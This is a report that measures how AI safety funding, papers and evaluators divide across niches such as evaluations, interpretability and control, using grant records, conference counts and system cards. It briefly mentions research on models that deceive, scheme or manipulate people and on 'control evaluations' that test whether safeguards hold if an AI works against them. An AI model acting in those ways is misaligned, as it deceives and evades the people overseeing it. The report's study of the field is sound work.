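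Three of the ten grants pay for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* describes tests of whether AI agents can speed up AI research. Open Philanthropy also funded Matthew Kenney for a project with the same description. The two recipients are probably the same team, but nothing in either record connects them, and a program that matches recipients by name would count them as two.

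Coders could disagree about whether the third benchmark is safety work. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* (2024) describes a $1.7 million grant to test how well language models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. The funder classed this as work on the risks of advanced AI, presumably because an AI that can do research could also speed up AI development. A stricter coder would call it a general capabilities test, the kind of work Arb left out of its 2025 review. Critics objected more strongly to a $1 million grant to Princeton University from the same call, because the professor leading that benchmark also builds AI agents.

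General support grants are the hardest to code, because the recipient can spend the money on anything it does. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes a new organization that would study how to evaluate models, "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive", and would also work on governance. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024) puts capability evaluations first and interpretability second. The two descriptions are useful evidence of how Apollo changed, but they don't show how much it spent on either area. Descriptions may also be out of date. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support* (2024) and *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) describe Palisade's work in identical words, so the second is weak evidence of what Palisade was doing in 2025.

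The last of the ten is a small Open Philanthropy grant for Samet Oymak's research on AI control and oversight at the University of Michigan.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated term | First coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | 4 years | Interpretability |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | $2,178,700 | None | Evaluations |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | 2 years | Evaluations |
| Palisade Research, 2024 | $1,680,000 | None | Evaluations |
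| Apollo Research, 2023 | $1,535,480 | None | Evaluations |
| Northeastern University | $1,095,017 | 2 years | Interpretability |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | None | Evaluations |
| Geiger's group | $737,000 | 2 years | Interpretability |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | None | Evaluations |
| University of Michigan | $100,000 | None | Other |
| **Total** | **$13,118,320** | | |

Under this first coding, evaluations account for six of the ten grants, four of the eight recipients (counting Kenney and the Algorithmic Research Group as one) and 65% of the money. Other reasonable rules change the share of money considerably.

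| Rule | Evaluations | Interpretability | Other | Not coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coding | 65% | 34% | 1% | 0% |
| Apollo's 2023 grant counts as interpretability | 53% | 46% | 1% | 0% |
| Center for Open Science excluded | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| Oxford's governance programme included | 46% | 24% | 30% | 0% |
| General support and start-up costs not coded | 24% | 34% | 1% | 41% |
| Only the first year of each grant | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0% |

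The last row spreads each grant evenly over its stated term and assumes that grants with no stated term last one year. This raises the share for evaluations because the interpretability grants all run for two years or more. Some grants with no stated term surely last longer than a year, so 82% is too high, but 65% may be too low as a measure of what the money paid for at any one time.

Interpretability ranks first only if the coder leaves grants for general support and start-up costs unassigned rather than guessing their niche. This matters for the claim about newcomers, because Apollo and Palisade are both on McAleese's list of organizations founded since 2023, and all three of their grants are for general support or start-up costs. The better-described grants went mostly to universities and established groups, so in this example the records are least specific about the organizations the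 claim concerns.

A published count should give the data's download date, because funders revise old entries. Good Ventures changed the amount of Palisade's 2024 grant two months after awarding it. It revised another grant, described in its *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* (2024), a year after the award.

### How much money there is

The next table gives rough totals for the larger funders of AI safety, including policy and training. Most of the totals are best guesses from public information in mid-2026.

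| Funder | 2025, $ million | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 226 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | Unknown | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 89 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | Unknown | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 27 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 234 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| **Total** | **541** | | **1,756** |

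Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund is an open platform where individual "regrantors" choose projects independently.

Coefficient accounts for about three quarters of the money, so a count in dollars mostly reflects one foundation's choices. A count of grants would reflect the choices of Manifund's regrantors slightly more than those of Coefficient's staff, even though the average grant is about $26,000 from Manifund and about $1.8 million from Coefficient. The many small grants may well be better evidence of what founders are trying to start, but few counts of AI safety funding use them.

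Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants it has published, from its AI fund and a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. The amount it gave to AI safety through unpublished grants is unknown. Its chief executive's letter reports $157 million for technical safety research alone in 2025, in more than 200 grants. The two sets of figures are hard to fit to the same list, because if all the technical grants were among the 226 published grants, the remaining 25 or so would have to average more than $9 million each. More likely, some technical grants are unpublished or share a row with others.

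Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) combines $14.5 million in grants to 24 recipients in a single entry. It groups the recipients under headings such as "Truthful and honest AI" but doesn't list how much each received. A coder has to label the entry "multiple", guess at a split, or leave it out. The entry equals almost a quarter of the $62 million that *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports for work other than evaluations that year.

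### How one call for proposals can change a year

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, nearly as much as its whole technical safety budget for 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas in five clusters. Stars mark the eight areas the funder favours most, and daggers mark three areas where applications face a high bar.

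| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first cluster is largely red-teaming and contains half of the starred areas. The third is mostly interpretability. The last cluster has two areas, conceptual work on the risks and wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and both have daggers. A researcher who could choose between topics therefore had a financial reason to move towards red-teaming and away from conceptual work. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew well. This partly supports the conjecture that what funders found easy to assess shaped the field, although the call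 came too late to influence founders in 2023 and 2024.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a call supplies a fraction *c* of the year's money, a niche gets a share *r* of the call, and it gets a share *b* of everything else. Its share for the year is

*s* = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*b*

If the call paid out exactly $40 million of the $157 million that Coefficient gave to technical safety in 2025, *c* is about 0.25. A niche that received 20% of the other money and 60% of the call's money would then have 30% of the year's total. But the call may have paid out much more, since Open Philanthropy had said it could spend "substantially more" if the applications were good enough. If the entire increase of $111 million since 2024 came through the call, *c* would be 0.71 and the niche's share would be 48%. In both cases the niche receives 20% of the funder's other money, and only the call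 makes it look more popular.

The categories in Open Philanthropy's $40 million call don't match those in other counts. "Control evaluations", for example, test whether safeguards would hold if an AI worked against them, so a coder could file them under evaluations, red-teaming or AI control. Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for capability evaluations, so anyone who used only the $40 million call to describe the year would undercount evaluations.

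Much of this money probably went to people who were not starting organizations. The call offered grants from $50,000 to $5 million for purposes that included computing costs, single projects and new university labs. It was also open to applications to start research organizations, but these faced more checks and a higher bar. Funding can therefore shift a lot in a year without any change in the niches founders choose.

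### What grant records distort or leave out

Grants are recorded in the year they are awarded, even if they last several years. Bau's lab at Northeastern received $562,128 over two years in November 2022, so the grant could have paid for interpretability research until late 2024, but it counts only towards 2022. This may explain part of the steep fall in funding for niches other than evaluations. Dividing each grant over its stated term would correct for this, but many records give no term.

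One large grant can also make up much of a year's funding. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The grant equals 23% of everything Coefficient gave to technical safety in 2025. Counting recipients as well as dollars helps guard against this distortion, since Redwood would count as one recipient.

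Recipients are harder to match across funders. Open Philanthropy gave $230,000 to Leap Labs for interpretability research, while another fund lists seed money for the same company under its founder's name, *Jessica Rumbelow*, because the company didn't exist yet. Combining the two databases without checking would count Leap Labs as two interpretability recipients. This error is especially likely with new organizations because their first grants often go to a person.

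Grant totals, like spending totals, can count the same dollars twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient has funded BlueDot Impact, which now makes small grants itself, and another fund has made grants through Manifund. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund also pools money from AI developers and philanthropies before passing it on. For the funders in the table above, the overlap is probably too small to change the totals much. It could still distort the total for evaluations, since many of the AI Safety Fund's projects are in that niche, including SecureBio's tests of AI agents and a study of how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems.

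These records mostly exclude government spending. The UK's AI Security Institute pays its staff from public money, so a count of philanthropic grants would miss the largest new evaluator. The institute is also a funder, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) directed applicants to the institute's grants for "systemic" AI safety and its bounties for new evaluations. Grant records also exclude the fees that AI companies pay to outside testers.

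### Venture capital

Investment matters most for interpretability and security, where founders have products to sell. A grant database can miss large sums raised this way, such as those raised by Goodfire, the largest of the new interpretability groups on McAleese's list. Goodfire announced its first round, of $7 million, in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Less than a year after its founding, it announced a $50 million round with Anthropic among the investors (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*), nearly as much as all of Coefficient's technical safety giving in 2025.

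The three rounds total $207 million, but counting all of it would overstate interpretability's share of safety funding. Investors are funding several years of growth at once, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* also describes a good deal of work with no direct connection to safety, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model. The prices put on the company don't measure research spending either. Its last round valued it at $1.25 billion, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported a possible sale at several times that.

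The evaluator Irregular ($80 million) and the security company Virtue AI ($30 million) have also raised large sums from investors. Theory groups have no comparable source of money. Counting only grants therefore makes the field look less concentrated in interpretability and security than it is, though nobody has published a count showing by how much. A fair count would report grants and investment separately and include only companies that meet the definition of AI safety used for the grants.

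### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally

Critics of the field add up the same grants to show who funds it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology, traces the money behind groups that warn about AI to a few donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fortune (2025) reported that her total was more than $1 billion by late 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

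In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at nearly $3 billion, combining grants already made with projections of future giving. The distinction matters because funders planned to give much more in 2026 than they had in the past. In the table of funders above, the 2025 totals and the amounts expected for 2026 add up to $2.3 billion, 76% of it expected money. Some of that money had been granted by October, but the sum doesn't show how much.

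The projections are also uncertain. The $350 million for Longview comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess at AI safety's share of a $1 billion plan covering several causes. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, but Coefficient later expected to give more than $1 billion. Forecasts can also be too low. In 2022, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* extended a straight line from seven years of data and predicted $105 million for 2025, about a quarter of the total in Coefficient's published grants.

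Combining research, policy and campaigning into one total makes sense for Weiss-Blatt's argument about the influence of a few donors, and the records support her point that a few donors supply most of the philanthropic money. But the total can't show which niches are crowded, because it doesn't separate a campaign for stricter laws from an interpretability lab. Projected money can't be sorted by niche until a funder has chosen the recipients.

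## Conference papers as a check on the organization counts

University researchers who work on AI safety without money from a safety funder are missing from the grant records and from most lists of organizations. They do publish, though, and peer-reviewed machine learning research appears mainly at conferences. Three of the leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept between 20% and 30% of submissions.

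### Sorting 55,794 papers

In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify every paper accepted at these three conferences since 2019, based on its title and abstract. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class covered work on the most advanced models and on AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers also used the model to assign each safety paper one of 17 subjects and to score how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale.

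In a second pass, the researchers searched the opening page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a fixed list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention, and picked the organization that seemed to have led the work.

They found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total.

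| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose about 15-fold, while the number of technical safety organizations on McAleese's list rose from 39 to 69. New organizations therefore can't account for most of the growth in papers.

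### A second count with similar categories

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did much the same with 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten are the same three, another general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. Silva mainly asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract. The study also counts papers by subject, so it can serve as a check on the three-conference study.

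The two studies agree closely on the growth of safety research. Silva puts safety's share of accepted papers at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Silva used a later version of the other study's DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes.

Silva also tested DeepSeek's labels by running Google's Gemma 4 on samples of the papers. With the samples weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research in 98% of cases. They agreed on the broad subject group in 85%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. A human then judged 30 papers that only one of the models had kept. DeepSeek had kept 18 that the human would have dropped, and had dropped none that the human would have kept. Silva had told DeepSeek to keep doubtful papers, and removed many of them later. The three-conference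 study relies on one model's labels, and its researchers admit that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They published the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can check individual cases.

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Share | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 761 | 35% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | 398 | 18% |
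| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | 127 | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% | 422 | 19% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% | 113 | 5% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% | 11 | 1% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% | 18 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% | 19 | 1% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% | 14 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% | 37 | 2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% | 21 | 1% |
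| Control | 9 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | No such category | | 91 | 4% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | No such category | | 13 | 1% |
| Four smaller subjects | 18 | 1% | 11 | 1% |
| **Total** | **2,328** | | **2,182** | |

Alignment training means training a model to behave as people intend, and scalable oversight is another name for what DeepMind calls amplified oversight.

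Interpretability is the largest subject in both studies. Together with red-teaming and evaluations of every kind, it makes up 43% of the safety papers at the three conferences and 59% of Silva's. Part of the difference arises because a paper that presents a new attack on a chatbot could count as either red-teaming or adversarial robustness, and Silva's model labeled such papers red-teaming much more often. If both subjects count as red-teaming, the figures are 56% and 65%.

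The studies disagree about the early years. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 but only 33% in 2025. One likely reason is that Silva counts attacks on chatbots as safety but attacks on image classifiers as reliability. Silva's 2020 sample was also small, with only 34 safety papers, about 19 of them on interpretability or monitoring, compared with about 417 in 2025.

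Silva's rule also means that part of the growth in safety papers may not come from new safety researchers. Someone who spent years attacking image classifiers and then switched to chatbots would enter the safety count without changing their methods or motives much.

### Why there are so few evaluation papers

Interpretability papers outnumber papers on dangerous-capability evaluations by 12 to 1 at the three conferences, although the two niches have similar numbers of staff on McAleese's list.

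Some of this gap comes from differences in the categories. "Dangerous-capability evaluations" is narrower than the evaluations niche on McAleese's list, and the 17 subjects include no general category for tests. Adding red-teaming, as the Arb team did in its 2025 review, raises the count from 55 to 341 and cuts the ratio to about 2 to 1. Silva's 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations suggest that other tests are spread across the other subjects or fall outside the safety class.

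The choice of papers also affects the counts. Silva left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are the natural place to publish a new test. The three-conference study probably did too, since it covers main-conference papers and its totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023 match Silva's exactly.

Evaluators also have less reason to submit to conferences. They mostly publish reports and web posts, and some of their results appear only as sections of a developer's system card. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which for the most advanced models is "like three years in the rest of the world". A government or company deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long. Transformer also quotes reasons David Krueger heard from safety researchers outside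 universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to write them.

Other subjects that depend on these researchers look small for the same reasons. The three conferences accepted nine papers on AI control in eight years, but Arb's review, which includes preprints and web posts, lists 22 for 2025 alone. Companies also publish much of their work on their own sites. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, found 86 posts on Anthropic's research page from 2021 to 2025. A reader replied that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program did not search.

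So the count of 55 is poor evidence that few people work on evaluations. The three-conference study accepts this kind of objection and says its figures show how safety is entering mainstream AI research rather than the state of the safety field as a whole.

### Who is behind the papers

The researchers could get the full text of roughly 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of these have a confirmed link to an organization, programme or funder on their list. The training programme MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). None of the three was a newcomer in 2023 to 2025.

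These rankings depend on the rules for giving credit. A fellowship programme counts as having led a paper even if only the acknowledgments mention it, which helps MATS. The language model also credited Mila more readily than companies for papers where only a co-author or mentor was affiliated with the organization. If every paper with at least one author from an organization counts, Google DeepMind ranks first with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in the most papers, with 120, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10.

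In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) did. The researchers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the share to about 17%. They also couldn't retrieve 45 papers from 2026, but the share would be only 20% even if all of them had a link. The fixed list is a more serious problem because it can easily omit new organizations and funders, which makes the share for recent years too low. Still, the list would have to miss more than two thirds of the linked papers for the true share to reach half.

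The list also includes large AI companies, and it counts a professor with an Open Philanthropy grant as linked even if they work at an ordinary university. So the share of papers from organizations devoted to safety must be lower than 16%, unless the list misses a lot of those organizations.

This supports the researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who told McAleese that he was leaving out many people at universities. An older forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, made the same objection to estimates of AI safety spending, which left out research outside the effective altruism movement.

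Author counts give a rough estimate of how many people the organization counts miss. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on safety and ethics with 20,690 different authors, or 3.2 per paper. At that rate, the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 would have about 2,600 authors, more than four times the 604 full-time equivalents at McAleese's active technical organizations. But most of these authors probably work on safety only briefly or part of the time. Of the 9,634 people in Roytburg and Miller's data who wrote only about safety, 87% had only one paper. If the 2,600 authors spent a quarter of their time on safety, they would add 650 full-time equivalents and roughly double McAleese's total.

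Not everyone thinks this work should count. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, Corm built a database of nearly 4,000 papers by starting with about 350 and following citations. Corm had the impression, but didn't measure, that most were not substantive and that their authors mainly wanted to publish something novel and advance their careers, not make a catastrophe less likely. The three-conference study can't settle this either, because it doesn't score papers on their relevance to the most extreme risks. Its researchers left that score out because they found language models poor at judging it.

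It would also help to know whether researchers outside the tracked organizations choose different subjects, but the totals give only a wide range. Interpretability, red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations could make up anywhere from 23% of the unlinked papers, if all 600 linked papers were about these subjects, to 58%, if none were. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could find the real figure by combining the subject labels with the list of linked papers.

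### A much broader count of articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety research across all of AI, including journals and preprints. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the data now cover 2019 to 2024. The country table in *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers in the same six years.

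Most of the difference comes from a much wider range of publications and a broader definition of safety research. ETO defines it as research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explanation and bias, as well as on keeping self-driving cars from killing people and credit-scoring systems from discriminating illegally. It excludes research agendas and most research on privacy. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to label a larger set. They trained a classifier on that larger set and used it to sort the remaining articles. ETO describes the results as estimates.

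Silva's comparison with Roytburg and Miller shows how much the definition of safety can change a count of the same papers. Roytburg and Miller also count robustness and the explanation of ordinary models as safety. Silva's collection included 1,882 papers that they had labelled safety. Silva's first screening classed only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

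ETO's data can't be used to test the claim about interpretability and evaluations because the published figures aren't divided into those niches. The figures also end before most of the recent growth, since three quarters of the safety papers in the three-conference study date from 2025 and 2026. But they show that safety research, broadly defined, is spread across many organizations. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, 646, which is only about 1% of the total. The rest of the top ten are seven universities and research institutes and two technology companies, and none of the ten is devoted to AI safety.

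Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third, while McAleese's technical list has one group at a Chinese university. A narrower definition of AI safety would probably exclude much of their work. But ETO also leaves out some Chinese research, because it includes only articles with an English title or abstract.

### Where researchers work and what founders start

Alignment training is the second largest subject at the three conferences, but McAleese's list has no such category. University researchers can do this work on openly available models, and AI companies need it to make their products usable, so it can grow without new organizations. A founder who looked only at a list of start-ups might wrongly conclude that nobody was doing it. Evaluating unreleased models, by contrast, requires a developer's permission and often tight security, which a dedicated organization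 can arrange more easily than a doctoral student.

Interpretability is prominent among both papers and new organizations, but the two counts are not independent. According to Transformer, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, and that "Funders need grant recipients". If the same funders and training programmes influence both founders and students, the counts may agree because of what those funders and programmes prefer.

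The number of papers can also keep rising while fewer organizations are founded. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on 323 recorded events, gives 2,191 safety preprints for 2024 and 3,813 for 2025, an increase of 74%. Preprints on interpretability rose from 257 to 657 (coincidentally, also the number of conference papers over eight years), while recorded foundings fell from 24 to 7. The post warns that its record is fuller for some years than for others. Its data on new organizations come from an analysis of the field's growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the fall may be partly due to organizations that had not yet been discovered.

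Agent foundations is small by both measures. McAleese lists only one new organization in that category, and the three conferences accepted 27 papers on it in eight years. In Silva's data, its share of safety papers fell from 18% in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. The number of agent foundations papers rose only from six to about eight.

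## Counts of outside evaluators taken from system cards and audit studies

Evaluation is the niche that people most often call crowded. Evaluators seldom publish at machine learning conferences, but many of their results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. The cards often name whoever ran a test, so counting those names shows which evaluators AI companies use.

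### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organizations that did them and to those organizations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same outside evaluators recur in different developers' cards.

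Developers' own staff therefore do most of the testing reported in the cards, and outsiders do less than a third. McAleese's list doesn't class these staff as evaluators, and much more evaluation takes place than you would infer from the three organizations in his evaluations category.

Counting evaluations also treats unequal amounts of work as equal, since running an existing benchmark may take a day and designing a new test may take months. Some outside work is hard to count this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes "holistic reviews", in which outsiders check whether a developer's test results support its conclusions about safety. Through such reviews, outsiders may well check more tests than they run. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports this way, it examines the reasoning behind many internal tests, but a count of evaluations might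 record the review as one item or omit it.

### Who pays the outside evaluators

The ICML paper found that outside evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In some cases a developer funds an organization that helps evaluate its models. METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies sell model use. Anyone mapping funders has to decide whether to count this in-kind support as funding.

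The paper also reports that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This is a weaker finding than it may sound, as one can see from the concentration index H used earlier. If *n* evaluations go at random to *k* equally likely funders, the expected index is

E(H) = 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)/*n*

If the 166 outside evaluations had 20 funders, the expected index would be 0.056, and the observed index would exceed 0.059 by chance only about one time in twenty. An observed index of 0.06 would therefore be statistically significant, but it corresponds to an effective 17 funders out of 20, which few people would call concentrated. How often the same few funders recur is more informative than the significance test.

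Evaluations by the same organization are not independent. If one organization ran 20 of them, its funders would appear 20 times because of a single decision to support it. A statistical test that shuffles individual evaluations would treat these as 20 separate decisions and overstate the concentration's statistical significance.

The result also does not show that funding is more concentrated in evaluations than in other niches. Coefficient Giving supplies about three quarters of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so funding for interpretability or theory might be just as concentrated.

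### How many people work for the evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated safety evaluators, including specialized nonprofits and government institutes, probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on the most advanced AI. The estimate draws on public information, although the co-authors included people from METR and Apollo Research. The study gives figures for three evaluators on McAleese's list.

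| Evaluator | McAleese, 2025 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | 21–50 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 15–20 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | over 100 technical staff |

McAleese's figures for METR and Apollo fall within the newer ranges, but his figure of 50 FTEs for the institute is at most half of the newer one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts another 25 FTEs for the institute on its non-technical list, but the total of 75 is still well below the newer minimum of 100.

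The next table shows how the institute's size affects the results for organizations founded from 2023 to 2025, leaving every other estimate unchanged.

| FTEs at the institute | All newcomers' FTEs | Evaluations | Evaluations and interpretability | Effective number of niches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute left out | 193 | 26% | 60% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 243 | 41% | 68% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 293 | 51% | 73% | 3.1 |

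Raising the institute's staff count to 100 brings evaluations to just over half of the newcomers' staff. The uncertainty about the other two evaluators, METR and Apollo, matters much less. With the institute still at 100, the evaluations share is 49% using their lowest figures and 54% using their highest.

The 51% is probably too high. Some of the institute's technical staff do other research, and only one organization's figure was corrected upwards, although McAleese's figures for Virtue AI and Palisade Research also look too low. If he had missed half the staff of every newcomer, the share for evaluations would still be 41%.

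"A few hundred" is also well above the 100 evaluation FTEs on McAleese's list. The three evaluators in the comparison account for 136 to 170 people if the institute has exactly 100, so the rest of the few hundred must work at places such as SecureBio or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the true number is 300 and the other niches again stay the same, evaluations would have 37% of the staff at active technical organizations instead of 17%.

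Brundage and colleagues put the institute's budget at £66 million a year, or very roughly $88 million. That is more than half of what Coefficient gave to technical safety research in 2025.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

In December 2025, eight organizations formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The founding members have different specialties, and only two are on McAleese's list.

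| Founding member | Specialty | Category on McAleese's list |
|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI agents can do on their own, and reviews of developers' risk assessments | Evaluations |
| Transluce | Tests that use a model's internal workings | Interpretability |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Not listed |
| RAND | Security and public policy, including biological and cyber risks | Not listed |
| AVERI | Methods and standards for auditing AI companies | Not listed |
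| Princeton HAL | Comparisons of AI agents on standard benchmarks | Not listed |
| The Collective Intelligence Project | Tests based on the public's values and concerns | Not listed |
| Meridian Labs | Software for running evaluations | Not listed |

Not all of the six missing members count as new organizations, since RAND dates from the 1940s and HAL is a university project. Still, the list places only one of the eight founding members under evaluations, so it is a poor guide to how many organizations work in that niche.

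The table also suggests that evaluations may be more than one niche. A pathogen expert at SecureBio couldn't easily take over METR's work on software agents. Apollo Research, which isn't a founding member, concentrates on deception. If METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute each had its own category on McAleese's list, the effective number of niches by staff would rise from 3.8 to 6.4. A fair comparison would have to split interpretability as finely.

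*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the Forum had twelve members by November 2026. Existing organizations can join, so the increase of four members doesn't show that four new evaluators had started. One member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, is a digital-rights group that dates from the 1990s.

Bak-Coleman mainly objects that many members share funders and people, and that effective altruism money funds much of the network. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organization Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at the funder Longview Philanthropy. Because of these ties, the twelve organizations may provide fewer than twelve independent opinions, though the ties don't show that any particular evaluation is biased.

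### Evaluators that system cards leave out

System cards name only the evaluators that developers choose to disclose. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues, and evaluators' contracts often restrict what they can publish. Unnamed testers add little to a map of evaluators, however many a company uses. Developers also decide which of their own tests to report, so the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68%.

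The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, could make later counts more complete. It calls for disclosure of who did an evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard also sets conditions on payments that depend on results and on when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

Some evaluators work mainly for regulators. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has red-teamed GPT-5 and, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*, will also assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the European Commission with SaferAI and SecureBio. Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant for a six-month task force at Apart Research that tests whether models manipulate people and sends the results to the EU's AI Office. Regulators can use such work even if no developer cites it in a system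 card.

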